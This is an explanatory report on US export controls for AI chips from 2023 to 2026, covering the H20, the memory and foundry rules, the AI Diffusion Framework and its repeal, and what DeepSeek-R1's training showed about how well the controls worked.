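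TPP and density both measure arithmetic, so neither reflected any of this. Restoring the old connection test would not have helped, since the 2022 rule covered a chip only if it also scored 4800 or more. BIS would have needed a limit on memory bandwidth to restrict the H20 for its strengths. The 2023 rule's preamble was mostly about training, which was a reasonable priority at the time. But a country also needs inference to use its models, including in the military systems that BIS gave as its reason for the controls.

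### Raimondo's warning

On 2 December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told a defence conference that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" and the chip still let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *We cannot let China get these chips*). She also asked Congress for more money for BIS, whose $200 million budget she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets.

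The Economist's *Picking losers* called the threat bombastic, since her department had taken a year to close the previous workaround. The H20's description had also been public for more than three weeks. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working with officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, 16 months after the speech, and allowed sales again that July.

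Raimondo could act overnight, because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. But her standard was much broader than the one her department had just published. The rule was meant to cover chips useful for training advanced models, while almost any modern data-centre chip "enables them to do AI". A company that followed the published limits could not know whether it had also satisfied the secretary. That uncertainty might deter a chipmaker more than the limits themselves, but it did not deter Nvidia.

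BIS also wanted a limit that would be harder to design around, so in the rule it asked industry for ways to build chips that could work together in small groups but not in large ones. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely within the set but send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second outside it. Each chip would use a tamper-proof secret key to prove that it belonged to the set. BIS offered to exempt such chips from 3A090. The proposal returned to limiting connections, but it would limit those needed to expand a training cluster, rather than those inside the server, which Nvidia had slowed in the A800.

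### How many A800s and H800s China bought

The new rule was due to take effect in mid-November, which would have given Chinese buyers a month to stock up. BIS had told commenters that a long delay in 2022 would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately. By then the A800 had been on sale for just under a year, counting from the first advertisements in early November 2022, and the H800 had been available for about seven months, since March 2023.

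Nvidia does not publish its sales by chip model, so the number of chips affected has to be estimated from the value of orders. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the rules could force Nvidia to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders. Nvidia had already filled its orders for 2023 and had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early. At an assumed price of $10,000 to $20,000 a chip, China stood to lose roughly 250,000 to 500,000 chips in 2024.

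If deliveries up to October 2023 were worth between a fifth of that sum and all of it, China had already received between 50,000 and 500,000 A800s and H800s. This is only a guess, because both the price and the share are assumptions and some of the money may have gone on other chips. Even 50,000 would be enough for several large training clusters. CSET expected Chinese companies to depend on these stocks for a while, and the new rule did not reduce them.

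The year of open sales may also explain why BIS received fewer than the 1,700 licence applications it had forecast for the first year of the 2022 controls. A Chinese company that could buy an H800 without a licence had little reason to ask an American supplier to apply for one to sell it an H100.

Losing these sales did not hurt Nvidia much at first. On the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors in a filing that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong. This weakened the argument that controls would deprive American chipmakers of money for research, at least while other customers would buy every chip that China could not.

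### Buyers outside China

The 2022 rule had applied to shipments to China, but BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. They included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

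The new requirement was meant mainly to let officials see who was buying chips, not to keep chips out of most of these countries. For those under a US arms embargo, BIS would presume denial, as it did for China. For the others, it would presume approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

BIS also required a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in the rest of the world. CSET described this as the first time BIS had used a buyer's headquarters to stop companies from getting round a control. For example, CSET wrote that BIS would probably deny an application to sell H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud, and judge one for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case.

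This was a major change from controlling chips only by destination, because BIS now also tried to control who owned them. But the worldwide requirement applied only if the exporter knew that a Chinese-headquartered company was involved, and BIS asked the public how easily exporters could find that out. The requirement also excluded chips eligible for the notice exception. CSET noted that a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam could buy RTX 4090s without a licence.

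The update left Chinese developers able to rent advanced chips through cloud services. A Chinese developer that rents time on an H100 in someone else's data centre never receives a chip, so BIS has no shipment to license. One commenter had warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS shared the concern, but instead of adding a limit on renting, it asked cloud companies what rules would be feasible and how they could tell whether a customer was developing a large model with dangerous capabilities. Identifying such customers is difficult because cloud companies do not normally inspect what customers do with the machines they rent.

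### Chinese chip designers and factories

With the A800 and H800 restricted, Chinese buyers had more reason to look for Chinese chips. BIS tried to restrict those too, adding two chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List on the same day as the update. On paper, Biren's BR100 had a TPP of 16,384, slightly above the H100's. Goujon and Kleinhans pointed out that Biren still needed a foreign factory such as TSMC's to make the chip, and the listing put that supply in doubt.

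BIS also told factories to treat a design from other Chinese customers as a warning sign if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The factory then had to investigate before making it. Factories could count transistors even when they could not easily calculate TPP from a design file.

A separate rule tightened the controls on chipmaking tools, including older lithography machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to restrict. Chinese factories had used such machines to make advanced phone chips, but AI chips are much larger, so defects spoil a greater share of them. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrated this with 20 random defects on one wafer, the disc of silicon from which factories cut chips. If the wafer held about 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors, 580 of them, or 97%, would still work. If it held 66 chips the size of an A100, 46 of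 them, or 70%, would work. This supports the belief that China could not soon make comparable AI chips in comparable numbers, although a government willing to pay for the waste could still make some.

Commenters had told BIS that the 2022 rule was already helping Chinese suppliers. BIS accepted that this might happen and asked for specific evidence of what Chinese companies could make. In a Reuters report relayed by TechPowerUp, an anonymous expert compared Nvidia's H20 with Huawei's 910B, then widely considered the best Chinese alternative. The H20 had less than half the 910B's speed on 32-bit numbers, but its faster connections between chips kept it competitive for work that needed many chips together. The 32-bit speed is a poor guide to AI work because developers mostly train large models on shorter numbers. The expert also said that the 910B was becoming more popular because buyers feared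 that Washington would restrict Nvidia's chips again.

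## The rules of December 2024 and January 2025: memory, foundries and worldwide licensing

Huawei's 910B, the Chinese chip that buyers were weighing against Nvidia's H20, relied on foreign factories more than its reputation suggested. It used imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found a processor die made by TSMC in Taiwan. The Biden administration issued three rules in its last seven weeks in office. Two were meant to stop China from building AI chips with foreign parts like these. The third, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, dealt with American chips that reached China through other countries by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The next administration abandoned it two days before companies had to comply.

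### High-bandwidth memory

For 26 months the chip controls covered processors but not the memory beside them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed this gap on 2 December 2024 with a new entry, 3A090.c, which uses a single ratio:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the memory package (mm²)

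HBM needs a licence for China if the result is above 2. Bandwidth alone would have made a poor test, because a designer can add up the bandwidth of many slow memory chips. HBM is valuable because it delivers so much from a small area. Typical figures for a single package show how far apart the types are:

| Memory | Bandwidth, GB/s | Area, mm² | Density | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
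| GDDR6 (graphics cards) | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | No |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes, with a possible exception |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Yes |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Yes |

BIS judged that every HBM stack then in production was over the limit, so the ratio served mainly to define HBM in a way manufacturers could not avoid by renaming their products. A second limit, 3.3, separated older HBM from newer. An American or allied company could send memory below this second limit to a packaging plant in China without a licence if the plant attached it to processors that were themselves below the 3A090 limits. If the plant's owner was not American or allied, the finished chips had to come back to the exporter, which counted the memory units. If the count was off by more than 1%, the exporter had to resolve the difference before shipping any more, and report it to BIS if it could not.

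The entry did not cover memory that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 with its 96 gigabytes of HBM, while Huawei could not buy the same memory for its own chips. This exclusion fits the aim of holding back Chinese chipmaking, but makes little sense as a limit on how much inference China could run.

A Chinese designer without HBM has no good alternative. To match the H20's 4 trillion bytes a second with graphics memory, a chip would need 63 packages with a total area of about 10,600 square millimetres, 13 times the area of the processor. Graphics cards carry about a dozen. When generating text for a single user, at two operations per byte read from memory, a chip with twelve of these packages would run at about a fifth of the H20's speed, however fast its arithmetic.

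China could also learn to make HBM, which connects stacked dies through metal-filled holes in the silicon. BIS therefore restricted the machines that etch such holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and the ones that thin the back of the wafer to expose them. It also claimed authority over more foreign chipmaking tools. BIS had found American equipment to be so common in chip factories that it told exporters to treat a single integrated circuit inside a foreign tool as a sign that the tool probably fell under US rules if it was going to certain Chinese factories on the Entity List. BIS generally exempted allied countries that could control the tools themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, but not CXMT, the Chinese memory company best placed to make HBM.

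Chinese buyers had expected the memory controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and exporters did not have to comply with the new limit until 31 December. The control could do little harm to them until those stocks ran down.

### TSMC's dies and the foundry rule

Huawei could not order from TSMC itself, because a 2020 extension of the foreign direct product rule had cut it off. The die in Huawei's 910B matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them.

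If that figure is right, the 910B is much weaker evidence than it had seemed that China could make its own AI chips, because a large share of the supply came from Taiwan. The case also exposed a problem that no change to the thresholds would have fixed, which is that a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) does not necessarily know how a finished chip will perform.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer could mislead a foundry. BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the threshold in its 2023 warning to foundries, could exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order a die just below that threshold and have another firm package it into a more powerful product. The contract might bar the foundry from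 examining the design file.

From 31 January 2025, foundries subject to the new rule could no longer rely on a customer's word that a chip fell outside the controls. BIS presumed that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon, was a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. Unless the foundry could rebut that presumption, it needed a licence to ship the chip anywhere.

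The easiest way to overcome the presumption was for the chip to come from a designer that BIS trusted. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia and AMD. Apple and Boeing were also on the list, since the presumption covers phone and aerospace processors too if they use a modern process. BIS provisionally accepted other designers headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country, as long as they gave the foundry information about their business, which it passed on to BIS every quarter. If a designer was in neither group, the foundry could package the chip itself, outside China, and confirm that the product contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could confirm the count.

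A factory can check these facts because it knows which process it used and can estimate the number of transistors from the area of the silicon. The count also covers everything in the package, which matters because Huawei's next chip, the 910C, joined two dies. The same week, BIS added 16 more organisations to the Entity List, including Sophgo. Fourteen were in China and two were in Singapore.

The rule's main weakness was provisional acceptance. Designers had to apply for full approval by 13 April 2026, but a few days before that deadline the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended it to 31 December 2026. A front company that passed as a small Taiwanese designer would have had almost two years before it needed to apply, although BIS would have had the foundry's quarterly reports on it. The rule also did little to constrain SMIC, China's largest foundry, which was already making dies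 for Huawei, in numbers that outside analysts dispute.

### The Framework for AI Diffusion

On 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The 2023 update had extended the licence requirement to 43 countries through which chips might be diverted to China. The Framework extended it to every country but removed most of the burden through exceptions.

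BIS had two competing aims, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes as spreading AI to users who pose no security concern and keeping it from strategic competitors. The rule was also meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Countries and companies that wanted large numbers of chips could get them in exchange for security measures. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule sorted the world into three groups, widely known as tiers.

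Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost as before. A company headquartered in the United States or one of these countries needed no licence for chips it installed in any of them, but it had to certify how it would use the chips. The certification included a promise not to rent a company from outside the group enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. This was a first attempt to limit cloud rental, which BIS had left unrestricted in 2023.

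China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau, stayed under a presumption of denial. All remaining countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between. BIS would presume approval for these countries until each used up its national quota, and then refuse further licences.

### What the quotas allowed

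BIS set each country's quota at 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. One H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the quota comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A country could double this by giving the US government certain assurances. Small orders needed no licence. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year if the seller shipped directly and the buyer certified that it was within the limit.

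Each limit allows fewer chips as chips get faster. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| National quota | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| National quota with assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |

The full quota of 49,900 H100s was a quarter of the number of chips in xAI's largest cluster at the time, though not all of xAI's chips were H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, the full quota would need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly twice the number used to train the most advanced models. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years. The small-order exception therefore suited universities and ordinary companies, but left any single buyer with far too few chips to train a leading model.

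It was less secure against a group of buyers. Thirty front companies that each bought 1,700 H100s could collect 51,000 in a year, more than the national quota, without applying for a licence. They would have had to sign false certificates, and each seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days, but BIS would still have had to notice the pattern.

The quotas also counted only chips in 3A090.a. The H20 fell below that entry's threshold, so Polish and Chinese companies could both have bought unlimited numbers of H20s.

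### Companies with advance approval

Large cloud companies could avoid the quotas by becoming "validated end users", which required them to pass a government review and meet security standards for chips, data and staff. Both the owner and the operator of a data centre needed this status, which BIS offered in two versions.

Companies from the United States and its closest allies could apply for a universal approval that let them buy any number of chips but limited where they could put them. A company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in countries in the middle group, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

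An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could install up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. Those 70,000 would exceed Malaysia's whole national quota. A smaller company with 20,000 could put only 1,400 in Malaysia, fewer than it could buy under the small-order exception. The percentages therefore favoured the largest firms, and a company that wanted to grow abroad had to grow at home too. It also had to tell BIS about each new data centre 180 days before the chips arrived.

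Companies from the middle group could apply for a national approval, which covered one country at a time and set a maximum that rose over the period. The White House said an approved company could buy up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, more than six times the basic national quota. A government-backed company in the Gulf could in principle have used this approval to build a very large data centre, but only if it satisfied American officials about its security and its dealings with China.

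### Model weights

The Framework also introduced the first US export control on AI models themselves. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without repeating the training. The new entry, 4E091, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3's.

No existing model exceeded the threshold for controls on model weights when BIS set it. Perkins Coie estimated the threshold at about twice the computing power used to train the most advanced models. Companies from allied countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them securely, while BIS would presume denial of licence applications for everyone else. The control also applied to foreign developers, because it covered any model above the threshold trained on chips subject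 to US controls.

BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. Restricting a closed model would be pointless if China could freely download its equal, so BIS also exempted any closed model that had taken less training than would be needed to match the best open one. This way, the threshold would rise as open models improved.

If a developer trained an open model further, the new version lost the exemption from control when the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the combined total, whichever was higher. For an open model originally trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit was about 6.7 × 10²⁵ more.

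### Objections and replies

Nvidia, which stood to lose sales under the Framework, attacked it on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, called it misguided, complained that officials had drafted it in secret, and argued that it would restrict widely available technology and weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Oracle, which was building data centres abroad, also stood to lose sales. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, argued that the Framework would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers.

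The European Union had a different complaint, that the rule divided its single market. Only ten of its 27 members were in the favoured group. A German company could install chips freely in Munich but needed a licence or validated status to install them in Warsaw. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The government of Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, also protested.

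The White House replied that most orders would fall under the small-order exception and that the closest allies faced almost no limits. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, argued that Chinese companies could not fill the gap because they could not make enough chips to export in quantity. The AI company Anthropic supported the Framework in April 2025 but asked BIS to make smuggling harder by lowering the limit on orders without a licence, and to let middle-group countries with secure data centres buy more chips.

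Heim's reply holds up well for the short term, since Huawei was struggling to supply China itself, but it is weaker over ten years. A country that expects Washington to limit its supply of chips has a reason to support another supplier, even one with little to sell yet. The complaint from Europe is harder to answer. BIS gave Switzerland and Poland the same default quota as countries through which chips were reaching China, and the Framework's defenders never convincingly explained what danger a data centre in Warsaw posed.

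### Rescission by press release

Companies were due to comply with most of the Framework from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime, as Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, as critics had argued.

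President Trump was about to visit the United Arab Emirates, a country in the middle group, to announce a joint 5-gigawatt AI campus. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* cites press reports that the project would involve hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The basic national quota was 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with assurances. American cloud companies with validated status could have added more, but a deal of this size would have been awkward to fit under the Framework.

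BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, the most unusual of which was about Chinese chips. US regulations forbid anyone to buy, use, store or service an item if they know it is connected with an export violation. BIS said that advanced chips from Chinese designers had probably been designed or made in violation of the export rules, and it named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this created a presumption against anyone who used the chips without confirming that the supplier had the right licences. BIS made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to take it apart or test it.

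The TSMC case made the presumption believable for the 910B. The presumption's practical purpose was probably to scare off foreign customers. Huawei would find it harder to fill any gap left by export controls if Malaysian or Saudi companies risked American penalties for using Ascend chips. Those penalties could include prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The threat meant much less inside China, because few Chinese users of Ascend chips had American business to lose.

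Another document warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips or services for training AI models on behalf of Chinese firms if it knew that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third listed signs of smuggling, such as a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, and recommended site visits and independent audits of data centres. The documents gave sellers more of the work of keeping chips from China but, unlike the quotas, did not limit how many chips a country could buy.

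### Eighteen months on the books

The Framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. A company that shipped H100s to Warsaw without a licence was breaking the written rules, although the government had said it would not enforce them. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own decisions about the risk.

The Framework had also moved some older requirements to new places in the regulations, including the 2023 licence requirement for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It was unclear whether this requirement still applied if BIS was ignoring the Framework, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS received questions about it. BIS did not confirm that the requirement still applied until it issued guidance in May 2026.

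In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can vote to overturn it. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun a process and told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected this argument in May. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found that the order not to enforce the Framework was final, applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do in practice. The department should therefore have submitted the order to Congress. The decision did not bring the Framework back into use.

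The "much simpler rule" that BIS had promised as a replacement was slow to appear. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

### What survived

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Framework on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), notes that nobody had ever enforced the Framework. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country groups and their quotas, and the control on model weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the small-order exception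 and the validated end-user scheme for data centres among the other provisions removed.

BIS kept two parts of the Framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The first is a licence exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store them, so that the controls do not hold up the supply chain. The second, more important part extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips from certain destinations to the whole world. BIS can therefore still claim authority over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Brazil, one of five countries for which the November rule added a licence requirement.

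The memory and foundry controls came from separate rules, so the repeal did not remove them. BIS left the HBM limit unchanged but tightened the foundry rule, giving designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they or their parent companies are based in certain places.

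## DeepSeek-R1: what it was trained on and what it showed about the controls

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS released the Framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and competitive programming. Anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had trained it on the H800, the chip Nvidia designed to fit the October 2022 rule. In December 2024, the company had put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by a sixth in one day, and critics argued that R1 had shown the limits of the controls.

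DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for it.

### The model underneath

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 accounts for about 95% of the computing in the table below, so most of what R1 can show about chips depends on V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and the main run took a little under two months. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included figures for R1 only in the revised version that *Nature* published in September 2025.

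| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek estimated the dollar figures by multiplying the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It wrote that V3's total excluded all earlier research and test runs. V3's final training also used answers from an early R1-type model, and the total probably excludes the cost of developing that model too. Buying the 2,048 chips at $20,000 each would have cost about $41 million.

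### How DeepSeek saved computing power

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, large blocks of the model are split into many smaller ones, the experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

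That is about ten times as many as GPT-3 needed. If every token had used all 671 billion weights, the total would have been 18 times as high, though the model would probably also have been better.

Mixtures of experts predated V3. Google had used one for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral described one in a paper published in January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture built on earlier work.

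DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so one extreme value can force the software to round all the others coarsely. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups and gave each group its own scale, so an extreme value affected only its own group. Its engineers also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. They moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

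The H800's weakness was its slow NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server. The earlier GPT-3 estimate, which put the H800 22% behind the H100, assumed that eight chips split every layer's arithmetic. DeepSeek avoided that method in training and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Tokens then had to travel between servers to reach their experts, and without further work the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

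DeepSeek wrote scheduling software, DualPipe, that moves one batch of data while the chips calculate on another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the network between servers at 50 gigabytes a second (GB/s), and NVLink then carried it to the right chips inside each server at 160 GB/s. DeepSeek wrote parts of this software in a low-level language for Nvidia chips and reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, for moving data.

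The network between servers was slower than NVLink, and the 2022 rule had not caused that. Companies with H100s commonly used networks of the same speed, so much of this software would have been worth writing for H100s too.

Each H800 averaged about 343 trillion useful operations a second during V3's main training. The A100, which BIS had banned, can do at most 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

### How R1 learned to reason

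DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by giving the base version of V3 problems with answers that a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran computer code on a set of tests. Training then made the better answers more likely, using a score that compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

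If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The common alternative needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate an answer's likely reward. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

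DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. During training, its answers became longer, it began to check and revise its work, and its accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So for R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, then about 800,000 more, and a second round of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

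R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It was slightly behind o1 in programming contests and much further behind on short factual questions, where it got 30% right against o1's 47%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from China. Independent evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that adjusts for writing style.

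DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, both on 512 H800s. CTV News reported only the 80 hours, but the widely quoted cost of $294,000 also covers R1-Zero and the training examples. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 excludes the roughly $6 million spent on V3.

### The market reaction

Investors in January 2025 did not yet have the $294,000 figure and instead associated V3's $5.6 million with R1, a model as good as o1. The V3 figure had attracted much less attention when DeepSeek published it in December. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store. According to a Reuters report carried in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, the app set off a worldwide selloff in technology shares.

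On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) puts the loss at $589 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Sellers reasoned that if a leading model cost only $6 million to train, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

Many people were comparing the cost of one training run with the entire spending of American AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote a few days later that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it is roughly four to nine times V3's figure. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The higher estimates are plausible only if they include research and hardware,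 because DeepSeek's figure for the training run is consistent with the size of the model and the speed of the chips.

### What chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek did not say in either paper how many GPUs it had in total. A Chinese interview with Liang from July 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, mentions a reserve of 10,000 A100s at High-Flyer. DeepSeek confirmed in the Nature version of the R1 paper that it had used A100s for early experiments on a smaller model, but did not say how many. Ten thousand A100s can do about 50% more 16-bit arithmetic than the cluster that trained V3. If High-Flyer bought them before the letter of August 2022, it did so legally.

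The best-known outside estimate is much higher. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips, according to ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. Amodei had told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but he later corrected himself, saying SemiAnalysis had described a mix of all three. The difference matters because DeepSeek could have bought H800s and H20s legally, while any H100s had very likely been smuggled.

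In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the controls began, according to CTV News. That claim rests on the officials' word. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, and later confirmed that it had delivered the chips used for R1 before they were restricted, The Decoder reported. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. But both accounts could be true, since DeepSeek could have trained R1 on legal H800s and used smuggled H100s for something else.

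In July 2026, minutes and a recording of an investor meeting held that year leaked. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang says in the minutes that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Beliūnas puts the fleet described in the recording at 20,000 GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's 50,000 unless the two figures count different things.

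Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed that the minutes were genuine when Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported on them. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that within days DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its funding round. The suspension makes the leak more likely to be real, but it does not authenticate any particular remark. The remark also does not show when DeepSeek acquired such chips, so it is weak evidence about R1.

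The same is true of a more recent finding. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected "fingerprints" of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in Chinese models. Blackwell chips had only just begun reaching customers when DeepSeek released R1.

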